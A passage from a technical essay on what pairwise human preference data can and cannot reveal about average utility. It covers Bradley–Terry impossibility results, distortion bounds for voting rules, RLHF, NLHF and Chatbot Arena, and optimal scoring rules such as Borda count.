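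Shirali and colleagues prove a more general result for any continuous link function and any number of options. No algorithm can find the right ranking even slightly more often than chance if the number of comparisons it needs can depend on the average utilities but not on how utility is spread across people.

One of their proofs works by dilution. Multiplying everyone's utilities in a population by 100, and adding enough indifferent people to make the original population 1% of the total, leaves average utility unchanged. In the diluted college-aid example, 0.8% of users lose 100 units, 0.2% gain 1,000 and 99% toss a coin, so the average is still +1.2 and the win rate is 49.7%. The diluted population with the slight need has the same win rate but an average of −0.6. Larger multipliers bring every win rate as close to 50% as one likes, until a dataset of any fixed size looks like coin tosses.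 To beat chance for every population, a learner would then have to return each possible ranking with better-than-chance probability from effectively the same dataset. This is impossible because three options have six rankings, and six probabilities that each exceed one sixth cannot add up to one.

Comparisons can sometimes reveal which option has the higher average utility without revealing the size of the difference. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, consider two annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model and appear equally often in the data. They prove that for any algorithm and any error bound, there are utilities for which the algorithm's estimate of the annotators' mean utilities is off by more than that bound. With two options and β = 1, a win rate of 51% could come from two annotators who both prefer the first option by 0.04 units. It could also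 come from one who dislikes that option by just under 3.9 units and another who likes it by thousands. The first option has the higher average in this special case, because when two equally weighted annotators disagree, an option's win rate exceeds 50% only if the annotator who favours it has the stronger preference. When the groups are unequal, as in the examples above, an option can win more than half of the comparisons and still have the lower average utility.

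Comparisons can reveal more when voters fall into a few types and there are many options, because the win rates then form a more detailed pattern than a single pair can provide. Procaccia and colleagues point out that their theorem does not contradict earlier positive results on mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, which require enough options. An analyst who relies on this pattern has to assume the number of types and the form of each type's errors, and the dilution argument still shows that no fixed amount of data is always enough.

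If the gaps vary little across people, an analyst who knew their variance V could correct the fitted scores for the spread of opinion. The win rate is then approximately F(d̄) + ½F″(d̄)V, where d̄ is the average gap and F″ measures the curvature of the link function F. However, Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that minimises an average loss over the data, as most practical learning methods do, can consistently estimate V from anonymous comparisons. This is because a yes-or-no answer from an unknown person provides information only about the probability of a yes. Linked answers from the same person, response times or payments could provide more, but these are data beyond anonymous comparisons.

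### One person answering many times

The Bradley–Terry model recovers differences in utility when all the answers come from one person. Suppose a student with β = 1 compares the grant response with the alternative 1,000 times, with an independent error each time, and picks the grant response 731 times. The natural logarithm of 731/269 is 1.00, so the student values the grant response one unit more than the alternative. With several options, as Procaccia and colleagues note, the fitted scores converge to the person's true utilities, up to an added constant, as each pair is compared more times.

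The calculation works because F applies to a single gap, so the analyst can invert it. Pooling averages F(d) over many people first, and inverting that average doesn't give the average of d. The calculation also requires some error in people's choices. If a student chose the grant response all 1,000 times, the analyst couldn't tell whether the student had a strong preference or rarely made errors, and so couldn't calculate the size of the gap. People who remember their earlier answers and repeat them will seem more certain than they are.

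Even in the favourable case, the unit of utility remains unknown. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) makes this point for a model with normally distributed errors. Multiplying all utilities by a constant and dividing the precision of the answers by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. Likewise, in the Bradley–Terry model, the data determine only the product of β and the utilities.

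The unknown unit hardly matters for one person, whose gaps all share it, but it matters when averaging across people. Suppose one student picks the grant response 88% of the time and another picks the alternative 73% of the time. If β = 1 for both, their gaps are +2 and −1, and the grant response is better on average by half a unit. If the second student answers less carefully, with β = ¼, the gap that produces the same 73% is −4, and the grant response is worse on average by one unit. Repeating the comparisons cannot show which β is correct for the second student. An analyst must therefore assume something about how precisely different people choose to compute an average utility from comparisons.

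### What disagreement can mean

The same split can have very different causes, as in the three populations behind a 20% win rate. Without assuming utilities or a Bradley–Terry model, Saravanan and colleagues worked out exactly how much an analyst can learn about those causes from different kinds of answers.

They describe a question with three numbers. The direction, μ, is the share of answers that truly favour the first option minus the share that truly favour the second, and ranges from −1 to +1. The share of answers with no strict preference, α, includes ties, refusals and cases where a person finds the options incomparable. Lasting disagreement, τ, is the variance in direction across people. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendency and 1 if half the population always picks one option and half always picks the other.

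If people without a preference toss a fair coin, the win rate is (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous answers determine μ. They limit the other two numbers only through two inequalities:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Every combination that satisfies both is possible. For an even split, μ = 0 and the feasible region is the triangle where α + τ is at most 1. Its corners correspond to erratic answers from identical people (α = 0, τ = 0), a lasting division (α = 0, τ = 1) and a population with no preference at all (α = 1, τ = 0). The region shrinks as the vote becomes more lopsided. With a win rate of 90%, μ is 0.8, so at most 20% of answers can come from people without a preference, and τ cannot exceed 0.36.

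Asking the same people again identifies τ. If their errors on the two occasions are independent, τ is twice the difference between the rate at which two random people disagree and the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier answer. In an even split, two random people disagree half the time. If individuals contradict themselves 20% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6, so most of the disagreement is lasting. Asking again does not identify α, because someone who has no preference and tosses a coin gives the same pattern of answers as someone who has a preference but answers erratically.

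An analyst can identify α by offering an option to abstain and counting how many people use it. This does not reveal τ, so identifying all three numbers requires both repeated questions and an abstention option. Saravanan and colleagues checked this on simulated populations in which the right response was to average out noise, tailor answers or ask further questions. A rule based only on anonymous answers did little better than chance, and only a rule that used both repeats and abstentions reliably found all three responses. Because they built the populations from their own proofs, the simulations confirm the mathematics but do not test whether real annotators behave this way.

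The coin toss is an optimistic assumption. Suppose 10% of people prefer the first option, 30% prefer the second and 60% have no preference, but three quarters of those with no preference pick whichever option comes first on the screen. The first option then wins 55% of the comparisons, although people with a preference favour the second by three to one. If the analyst does not know how people without a preference choose, the comparisons no longer identify even μ. Randomising the order of the options would correct for this bias, but not for a habit of picking the longer or more familiar answer.

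All three numbers together do not determine average utility. In both populations in the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, people split evenly, never change their answers and always have a preference, so μ = 0, τ = 1 and α = 0. But average utility is +1 in one population and −1 in the other. Repeats and abstentions show what kind of disagreement there is, which helps a developer decide how to respond, but they do not measure how much is at stake for each side.

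### What pairwise data do identify

Unlimited comparisons do determine win rates, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as the proper target of preference learning. Win rates are enough to predict which of two responses a random member of the same population would pick. Many applications need only that prediction, and the impossibility theorem does not prevent a model from making it well.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that a Bradley–Terry fit recovers scores that reproduce the win rates, if such scores exist. Otherwise, it converges to the closest set of win rates that the model allows. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, averaged over pairs according to how often people compared them.

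A perfect fit to the Bradley–Terry model doesn't show that the scores are utilities. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model fits exactly whenever the winning and losing responses to a given prompt are statistically independent. A response's score is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. A response that is three times as common among winners as among losers scores ln 3, or about 1.1.

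A developer can create this independence deliberately by drawing preferred responses from a good model and rejected ones from a bad model. The resulting dataset fits perfectly even if nobody compared the responses. The fit is also perfect in the college-aid example, whether the low-income students' need is large or small.

### The same problem in happiness surveys

Economists have debated a similar problem with surveys that ask whether people are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". A respondent's answer shows which range their happiness falls in, but not where in the range it lies or how wide the range is. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang concluded that, without assumptions about how happiness is distributed, such answers almost never reveal which of two groups is happier on average.

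One group has higher mean happiness on every scale that preserves the order of happiness levels only if, at every level, the share of that group above it is at least as large as the other group's share. A survey with three answer categories shows these shares at only two cut-offs. Researchers usually estimate the others by assuming that happiness is normally distributed within each group. Bond and Lang show that, under this assumption, the ranking of the two means holds on every such scale only if the groups have exactly equal variances.

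Suppose estimated mean happiness is 0.2 for one group and 0 for the other, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. Replacing each happiness level h with eʰ keeps everyone in the same order and changes no survey answer. But the means become about 2.0 and 3.1, so the second group is now happier on average. Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and could reverse the standard results in each with transformations they considered plausible.

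A pairwise choice is an even coarser scale of the same type, because it shows only whether a person's utility gap between the two options is above or below zero. One advantage over a happiness scale is that zero means the same thing for everyone, whereas Bond and Lang's tests rejected the assumption that different groups use the same cut-offs for happiness.

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020) that a reversal is often possible only if respondents use the scale in a strongly nonlinear way. They cite evidence that people treat the steps of a response scale as roughly equal, and in German survey data they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they studied. This is a good defence of scales with many steps, but it helps much less with votes alone, since a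 scale with a single cut-off has no steps whose spacing could be roughly equal.

Another reply is to compare medians, as *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (Le-Yu Chen, Ekaterina Oparina, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Sorawoot Srisuma, 2022) does. A transformation that preserves order cannot change which of two groups has the happier median member, so medians can be ranked reliably even when means cannot. With comparisons between options, this leads back to majority rule, because the median of voters' utility differences favours whichever option wins more than half the votes. In the college-aid example, the median utility of the grant information is −1, however much the low-income students would gain from it.

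## How much welfare can be lost in the worst case

A rule that cannot always select the option with the highest average utility may still select one that is nearly as good. Its distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the option it selects. A rule with a distortion of 3 always selects an option with at least a third of the best achievable average, and a rule with a distortion of 1 always selects the best option.

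Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced the measure with software agents in mind. Such agents, unlike most people, usually assign an exact utility to every candidate, but an election uses only the order in which they rank the candidates. For a voting rule f, the definition is

distortion(f) = sup [max_a ū(a) / ū(f)],

where ū(f) is the average utility of the option that f selects, or its expected value if f selects at random. The supremum, which is in effect the maximum, covers every population that satisfies the stated assumptions.

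Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give an example in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021). Half the voters prefer *a* to *b* and half prefer *b* to *a*, so the rankings give no reason to favour either option. Suppose a voting rule selects *a*. The voters who prefer *a* may be almost indifferent, with a utility of about ½ for both options, while the others have a utility of 1 for *b* and 0 for *a*. The average utility is then about ¼ for *a* and ¾ for *b*, a ratio of about 3.

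Distortion is a ratio of utilities, so any figure for it depends on what counts as zero. The ratio makes sense only if the utilities are non-negative and have a meaningful zero, and the lottery method of measuring utility does not provide such a zero. In the college-aid example, adding 1 to every utility removes the negative numbers and gives averages of 2.2 with the grant information and 1 without it, a ratio of 2.2. Adding 10 instead gives averages of 11.2 and 10, and the ratio falls to 1.12, although everyone's preferences are as strong as before.

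### What exact rankings can guarantee

When voters rank m options without error, the best achievable distortion depends heavily on what one assumes about their utilities.

| Assumption | Best deterministic rule | Best random rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities are any non-negative numbers | no finite limit | m |
| Each voter's utilities add up to 1 | proportional to m² | proportional to √m |
| Voters want to minimise a distance | 3 | between 2 and 3 |

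The first row follows from the possibility that one voter cares vastly more than all the others. Suppose 99 voters prefer a and one prefers b. If the rule selects a, the lone voter's utility for b could be a million times everyone else's. If it selects b, the other 99 could have the enormous utilities. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) notes that, with many voters, no rule can then do better than ignoring the ballots and picking an option uniformly at random, which selects the best of the m options with probability 1/m.

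The usual remedy is to assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1. This limits how much any voter can affect the average, but it also ignores that the decision may matter more to some voters than to others.

Even so, deterministic rules can lose a great deal of welfare. Plurality, which selects the option with the most first places, is the best of them up to a constant factor. Its winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters, and each of them values it at 1/m or more, because a favourite is worth at least as much as the average option. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m². No option can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most m².

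A matching example shows why other deterministic rules cannot do much better. Suppose there are ten options. Each of eight options is the favourite of an eighth of the voters, and each of the other two is the second choice of half the voters. If the rule selects one of the eight favourites, the voters who rank it first may value all ten options equally, at 0.1 each, while nobody else values it at all, so its average utility is 0.0125. One of the two common second choices may be worth 0.5 to half the voters, for an average of at least 0.25, which is 20 times as much. Selecting a common second choice is no safer, because the voters who rank it second may care only about their favourites.

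Borda count has infinite distortion. Suppose three equal groups rank four options x-b-y-z, y-b-z-x and z-b-x-y. Option b is everyone's second choice and wins the Borda count. But if each voter values their favourite at almost 1 and b at almost 0, then x, y and z each have an average utility of about a third, while b has almost none. Option b also beats each of the others by two to one, so every rule that always elects an option with such clear majorities also has infinite distortion.

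Random selection lowers the worst case because the rule can spread its probability over several options instead of committing to one. Suppose there are 100 options and ten of them are each the favourite of a tenth of the voters. Any rule gives at least one of those ten a probability of 0.1 or less. Let that option be worth 1 to its supporters, who value the others at 0, and let everyone else value all options equally, at 0.01. Its average utility is 0.109, and every other option's is 0.009. The rule's expected average utility is therefore at most 0.019, and its distortion is at least 5.7. Similar examples give a lower bound that grows with the square root of m, the number of options. Anshelevich and colleagues describe a random rule that comes close to this bound. Half the time it picks an option uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks in proportion to the options' total scores, with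 each voter giving 1 to their first choice, ½ to their second, ⅓ to their third and so on.

Distortion can be bounded by much smaller constants if voters and options are points in a space, such as a political spectrum, and each voter wants the selected option to be close. Distortion is then the worst-case ratio of the voters' total distance from the selected option to their total distance from the best option. The lower bound of 3 for deterministic rules comes from an election with two options, a and b, one unit apart, in which half the voters stand midway between them and half stand exactly at b. If the rule selects a, the average distance is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, three times the average of ¼ for b. The Copeland rule has a distortion of 5, and in 2020 Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a rule that achieves 3.

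The geometry helps because it limits how sharply voters can disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) object in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this limit is too strict. If one voter likes both x and y, and another likes x, the geometry requires the second voter to like y to some degree. That may hold for positions on a tax rate, but two people who both like short answers may want very different things from a poem.

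In the same 2026 paper, Ge and colleagues also restrict utilities by describing each option with d non-negative features that add up to 1, and each voter with d weights that add up to 1. A voter's utility for an option is the sum of the option's features, each multiplied by the voter's weight for it. The options must also be varied enough that some mixture of them reproduces each voter's weights. The best distortion is then proportional to √d for random rules and lies between d² and d³ for deterministic ones. These guarantees don't depend on the number of options, m, so adding a duplicate option leaves them unchanged, whereas a bound that depends on m gets worse with every copy.

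One deterministic rule picks the option that has the most of each of the d features, then holds a plurality vote among these finalists. Every voter puts a weight of at least 1/d on some feature, and the finalist for that feature has at least 1/d of it, so every voter values some finalist at 1/d² or more. There are at most d finalists, so the winner gets at least 1/d of the votes and average utility is at least 1/d³. This is an improvement when the number of possible responses is enormous, but the guarantee is still weak. Language models represent text with hundreds or thousands of features, and even a loss factor of only √d would be about 32 with 1,000 features.

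### How Bradley–Terry noise limits the loss

Unlike exact rankings, comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise produce win rates that partly reflect how much voters care. In the example with distortion 3, the nearly indifferent half of the voters would split about evenly between a and b with this noise, so b would win about 75% of the comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues work out how much this helps. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone has the same choice precision β, and that the analyst has unlimited comparisons. People's utilities can otherwise differ in any way.

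Their proofs replace the curved logistic function σ with straight lines. Let d be a person's utility gap between options x and y. As d rises from 0 to 1, the curve σ(βd) − ½ flattens. It therefore lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope T = β/4, and above the straight line that joins its two ends, which has slope C = σ(β) − ½. For negative gaps the curve is a mirror image, and the line with slope C lies above it. Since utilities are non-negative and T is larger than C, both cases give

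σ(β[u(x) − u(y)]) − ½ ≤ T u(x) − C u(y).

The right-hand side is linear, so averaging over people turns utilities into average utilities and the left-hand side into a win rate:

p(x, y) − ½ ≤ T ū(x) − C ū(y).

Exchanging x and y gives the lower bound p(x, y) − ½ ≥ C ū(x) − T ū(y). If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the first inequality implies that ū(y) is at most T/C times ū(x). This ratio, called R below, is

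R = T/C = (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

The worst-case welfare ratio is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. Noisier choices give a better guarantee because they keep people on the nearly straight part of the curve. However, an analyst then needs more comparisons to tell a win rate from 50%. Clear victories also limit the loss. If x wins 80% of its comparisons with y at β = 5, the same inequality implies that y has at most 1.58 times the average utility of x.

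Unlike the classical bounds, R does not depend on the number of options. The guarantee does weaken as people have more to gain or lose, because the scale from 0 to 1 has to cover the most extreme utilities in the population. In the college-aid example with a precision of 1 per unit of utility, utilities run from −1 to +10. Rescaling that range of 11 units to run from 0 to 1 makes β equal to 11, so R is 5.5. If low-income students gain 100 units from the grant information, the range is 101 and R is about 50. The actual ratio in that case is 20, with the worst outcome for any user counted as zero.

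### A population that defeats every rule

Gölz and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee a distortion below R when each person makes one comparison and there are many options. Their construction has one special option, a, and many ordinary ones. These are the figures for β = 5 when the majority values each ordinary option at 0.1.

| | Share | Utility of a | Utility of each other option | Chance of choosing a over another option |
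|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 19.9% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Majority | 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 | 37.8% |
| **Average** | | 0.199 | 0.080 | 50% |

The minority almost always votes for option a, which exactly offsets the majority's slight tendency to vote against it. Everyone is indifferent among the other options, so every win rate is 50%. Yet option a has 2.48 times the average utility of any other option. This population closely resembles the college-aid users.

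The data are the same whichever option is special, so a rule cannot favour it. With 100 options, any rule must select at least one with probability 1% or less, and that one may be option a. The rule's expected average utility is then about 0.081, and its distortion is 2.45. Adding options and reducing the majority's utility brings the distortion arbitrarily close to R. For example, if the majority values the ordinary options at 0.01, a minority of 2.5% is enough to balance the votes, and option a is 2.53 times as good as the others.

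If each person answers more than once, the answers no longer look exactly like coin tosses. Two independent comparisons between a and ordinary options would both go to a 31% of the time, because the minority picks a almost every time. An ordinary option would win both of its comparisons with other ordinary options 25% of the time. An analyst who links each person's answers could therefore identify a. Borda count and most other familiar rules do not use these links, and Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to every rule under which an option that loses to all the others is chosen with probability at most 1/m. They raise the majority's utility for the ordinary options very slightly, so that a narrowly loses every comparison.

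### The bounds for Borda count

Borda count, which determines how a standard reward model ranks options, has a finite distortion under these assumptions. The proof uses the linear bounds twice. Let w be the Borda winner, o the option with the highest average utility, and ū(μ) the average utility of the options that w and o face, weighted by how often each appears in the data. Averaging the bounds over opponents gives

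BC(w) − ½ ≤ T ū(w) − C ū(μ) and BC(o) − ½ ≥ C ū(o) − T ū(μ).

The winner's Borda count is at least ½, because that is the average over all options, so the first inequality implies ū(μ) ≤ R ū(w). Since BC(w) is also at least BC(o), the two inequalities together give

C ū(o) ≤ T ū(w) + (T − C) ū(μ).

Combining ū(o) ≤ R ū(μ) with ū(μ) ≤ R ū(w) gives ū(o) ≤ R² ū(w). The first inequality compares the best option with the winner's typical opponent, and the second compares that opponent with the winner. At β = 5, R² is 6.42, so Borda count guarantees at least 1/6.42 of the best average utility.

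In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove a bound of 2R, or 5.07 at β = 5, which is tighter than the earlier bound when β exceeds about 3.8. They prove the same bound for the Copeland rule.

Borda count cannot match the best possible guarantee, though. Gölz and colleagues construct populations in which its distortion exceeds R for every β, and their formula gives 3.48 at β = 5. In these populations, one option, b, appears in almost all comparisons. The best option ties with b, while a poor one narrowly beats b because many people slightly prefer it to b. Borda count selects the poor option because of that narrow win. For large β, its distortion is close to β, about twice the minimum.

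### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning from human feedback

A maximal lottery is a random choice among options, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery beats it on average. One lottery beats another if the margin p(x, y) − p(y, x) is positive on average when x is drawn from the first and y from the second. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras and to Peter Fishburn, who developed it systematically. A maximal lottery always exists because finding one amounts to solving a two-player game in which each player picks an option and the margin is the payoff.

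If one option beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery selects it with certainty. Otherwise it randomizes among options. Suppose a beats b by 60% to 40%, b beats c by 70% to 30%, and c beats a by 55% to 45%. The maximal lottery picks a with probability 4/7, b with 1/7 and c with 2/7. Its expected margin against each option is zero. Against a, for instance, it loses by 20 points when it draws b and wins by 10 points when it draws c, which is twice as likely.

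Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model toward such a lottery. It uses an estimate of how often people prefer one response to another, rather than a single score for each response. Training compares the model's responses with those of versions of itself, until no other policy would produce the preferred response more than half the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF has a distortion of exactly R, which is the lowest any rule can guarantee from one comparison per person. Let π be the lottery it finds. No option beats π on average, and that includes the best option, o, so the average win rate of π against o is at least ½. Averaging the upper linear bound over draws from π then gives

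0 ≤ T ū(π) − C ū(o),

and therefore ū(o) ≤ R ū(π). Borda count needs two steps because its winner has only proved itself against the typical opponent. A maximal lottery has to hold its own against every opponent, so it faces the best option directly.

With two options, a maximal lottery is majority rule, so in the college-aid example NLHF would leave out the grant information, as RLHF does. NLHF has a better guarantee over all populations, but it can still choose badly in a particular one. The better guarantee also depends on randomness. Alipour and Goyal prove that any deterministic rule that uses only win rates rounded to some fixed precision has a distortion of at least about ⅝β when β is large, compared with ½β for maximal lotteries.

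### When the model must stay near its starting point

RLHF and NLHF both penalise a language model for drifting from the reference model it started as. The penalty has the same effect as a fixed limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, so the fair benchmark is the best policy within that limit. The guarantee for NLHF still holds unchanged under this limit, because the proof only requires the best permitted policy to be one of the opponents. For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues show that the loss can grow exponentially with β.

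Their example has three responses. The version here uses β = 5 and rounder shares.

| Users | Share | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

In direct comparisons, a beats b 71% of the time. Both usually lose to c, but because of the minority, b beats c slightly more often (3.6% of the time) than a does (3.2%). Suppose c appears 200 times as often as a or b in the comparison data. Then nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from their comparisons with c, so the fitted reward model scores b above a.

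The mistake matters only if the policy cannot freely produce c, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. Suppose the reference model produces a and b equally often and c almost never. The limit may then let the policy move freely between a and b but hardly let it produce c more often. RLHF moves the policy toward b, and average utility ends up near 0.03 when it could have been near 0.194, which is 6.5 times as high.

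The loss grows so quickly because at high β the majority almost never picks a or b over c. Those comparisons therefore barely reflect its preference for a over b, and a tiny minority can outweigh it. With the shares that Gölz and colleagues use, a minority of 0.045% is enough at β = 10, and the ratio is about 220. The example also becomes more contrived, since c must be over 3,000 times as common in the data as a or b. NLHF avoids the error because it uses the direct win rate between a and b, however rarely people compared them.

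These results require a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference model produces. A developer could create this mismatch by reusing comparisons of another model's outputs. If the compared responses come from the reference model itself, nobody has shown that the loss can be exponential, and the strongest known lower bound is the one for Borda count. But if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF is unbounded for every β.

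### Leaderboards built from votes

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, shows users two anonymous answers to their own prompt and asks which is better. Its operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and rank the language models by their fitted scores. The language models are the options, and the hidden context is who is asking and what they want done. A language model that is slightly more pleasant in casual conversation can collect more votes than one that is far more useful for a smaller number of difficult tasks.

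Gölz and colleagues note that their bounds apply directly to Chatbot Arena. At β = 5, with the least favourable mix of comparisons, the top-ranked model could give users as little as 29% of the average utility of the best model on the list. Alipour and Goyal's bound guarantees at least 20%, but only if the site draws the two models in each pair independently. Chatbot Arena does not, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often, and for some ways of pairing models the possible loss has no limit.

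These figures describe what the voting data cannot rule out. They are not evidence that the current leader is a poor model, but they are a reason for operators to check whether the ranking changes when they reweight the pairs. Gölz and colleagues ask whether maximal lotteries or the Copeland rule would give more reliable rankings. The Copeland rule would at least remove the effect of how often each pair appears, as long as every pair has enough votes to establish a majority.

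### Objections to the measure

Under the classical measure, plurality is the best deterministic rule up to a constant factor, while Borda count and the Copeland rule have infinite distortion. Few voting theorists defend plurality, which lets similar candidates split their supporters' votes, and Gölz and colleagues regard such prescriptions as a major drawback of the classical framework. The results are correct, but plurality does well only because some voters always have the winner as their favourite, which is all the rule guarantees.

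Alipour and Goyal show that the order reverses when rankings are noisy. In their model, a voter picks a first choice with probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the option's utility, then repeats the process with the remaining options. Every pairwise comparison then follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose there are 100 options and β = 5. For 98% of voters, one option is worth 0 and the other 99 are worth 1 each, while the remaining 2% have the opposite utilities. The 99 good options split the majority's first choices and get about 1.0% each. The bad option gets 1.2% and wins under plurality, although its average utility is 0.02 and each of the others has 0.98. The best average utility is therefore 49 times the winner's, whereas under Borda count or the Copeland rule this ratio can never exceed 5.07 at this level of noise.

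Measuring lost welfare as a ratio is open to criticism. Alipour and Goyal observe that voters in these models respond to differences in utility, while distortion is a ratio of total utilities. If everyone values one option at 0.1 and another at 0.01, the second gets 39% of the votes at β = 5, even though its utility is ten times lower. The worst ratios also tend to occur when the difference in welfare is small. In the population that defeats every rule, the ratio comes closest to 2.53 when the majority's utility for the ordinary options is close to zero. When that utility is 0.01, the best option is ahead by only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is largest, at about 0.21, when the majority's utility is near 0.35, but the ratio there is only about 2.

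A worst case may also be unlike any population that a developer or an election official will meet. The lower bound's construction requires every comparison to be tied, and the exponential loss requires a response that dominates the comparisons but that the model almost never produces. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a short proof of the same optimal factor R, extend it to separate groups of users, and test several methods on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained each method on one simulated comparison per person and measured welfare with other people's ratings. The distortion of NLHF averaged 1.28 in whichever group fared worst. Coffee is a mild test, however, because large losses arise when a few people have much more at stake than everyone else, which is not the case for taste in coffee.

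## When rankings are a good guide to average utility

Distortion measures how badly a rule does on the worst population that could have produced the votes. An organiser often knows something about which populations are likely, and a rule that fails badly in a contrived case may do well in ordinary ones. Several economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for the rule with the highest expected average utility when voters' utilities are drawn from a known probability distribution.

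### What each rank is worth

Suppose a voter's utilities for three options are independent random draws, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The voter's ranking gives partial information about these utilities, because the largest of three draws tends to be high and the smallest tends to be low.

We can find the expected values by placing four points at random on a circle with a circumference of 1. They divide it into four arcs, and by symmetry each arc has an expected length of ¼. If we cut the circle at one of the points and straighten it into a line from 0 to 1, the other three points are the voter's utilities, and their expected values are ¼, ½ and ¾. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues use this argument in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* to show that the option ranked kth out of m has an expected utility of (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1).

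If n₁ voters rank an option first, n₂ rank it second and n₃ rank it third, its expected total utility is

¾n₁ + ½n₂ + ¼n₃.

The best choice is the option with the highest total. Subtracting ¼ from each weight and then multiplying by 4 doesn't change the winner, and it turns the weights into 2, 1 and 0, the points used in Borda count.

In the earlier example with options a, b and c, 60% of the rankings were a-b-c, 30% were b-c-a and 10% were c-b-a. Under the uniform assumption, the expected average utilities are 0.55 for a, 0.575 for b and 0.375 for c. Borda count put b first, which was a mistake given the example's utilities. But someone who saw only the rankings and believed the uniform assumption would have been right to choose b.

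Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) prove the general result in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*. If every utility is an independent draw from the same distribution, no rule that uses only rankings has a higher expected average utility than the scoring rule that gives each rank its expected utility. Their proof relies on the fact that, given all the ballots, a voter's expected utility for an option depends only on where that voter ranked it, not on the other ballots or which option it is. Boutilier and colleagues relax the independence assumption slightly by allowing one voter's utilities for different options to be correlated, as long as the distribution treats all the options alike.

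None of this contradicts the impossibility theorem, because the learner now only has to do well on average, and the assumed distribution supplies the information about the intensity of voters' preferences that the ballots lack.

### Other distributions and other standards

Borda count is the best rule when utilities are uniformly distributed, but other distributions require different weights. With three options, the weight for each rank is the expected utility of the option in that rank.

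| Distribution of utilities | First | Second | Third | Best weight for second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising density (2u between 0 and 1) | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The last column gives first place 1 point and last place none. With an exponential distribution, most options are mediocre and a few are outstanding, so a voter's favourite is often far ahead of the rest. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that a falling density like this one always moves the best rule toward plurality. When the density rises instead, voters like most of the options, and the best rule moves toward negative voting, in which each voter names only the option they like least.

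*Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules* (Pivato, 2016) points out that with three options, the best weights are those of Borda count whenever the distribution of utilities is symmetric. With more options, the best weights also depend on the distribution's shape. For seven options and normally distributed utilities, they run from 1 through 0.56, 0.26 and 0 down to −1, while Borda count uses 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 for the first four places. First and last places get extra weight because normally distributed utilities are further apart at the extremes.

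Using Borda count when another rule is best often loses little average utility. In a large electorate with three options and exponential utilities, the best rule achieves about 76% of the possible gain over choosing at random, Borda count achieves 75% and plurality 72%. This matters because Borda count is the only scoring rule that can be computed from pooled comparisons.

The choice of welfare standard can matter more than the distribution of utilities. Apesteguia and colleagues also derive approximate rules for maximin and for maximax, which judges an option by how much the person who likes it most would gain. With three options and uniform utilities, second place should earn ½ point under utilitarianism, ¾ under maximin and ¼ under maximax. Under maximin, the most important information is who ranks an option last, so the rule rewards options for avoiding last place. Plurality comes closest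 to maximax, though few people who use plurality would defend that standard.

### How much of the possible gain the rules achieve

Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, measured the effectiveness of voting systems when voters' utilities are independent and uniform. Effectiveness is 0% for a system that does no better than picking a candidate at random and 100% for one that always elects the candidate with the highest total utility. These are the results for very large electorates, as the GitHub user endolith transcribed them in *Some quotes from Weber (1978)*.

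| Candidates | Plurality | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.65% | 81.65% |
| 3 | 75.00% | 86.60% |
| 5 | 64.55% | 91.29% |
| 10 | 49.79% | 95.35% |

The figure for Borda count with m candidates is the square root of m/(m + 1). The fraction m/(m + 1) is the share of the variance in a voter's utilities, measured around the voter's own average, that a ranking explains. It rises from two thirds for a single comparison to ten elevenths for a ranking of ten candidates, because a candidate who beats eight out of nine rivals is probably very good. Plurality discards everything below first place, and it loses more as the number of candidates grows. The classical worst-case analysis puts the two rules in the opposite order.

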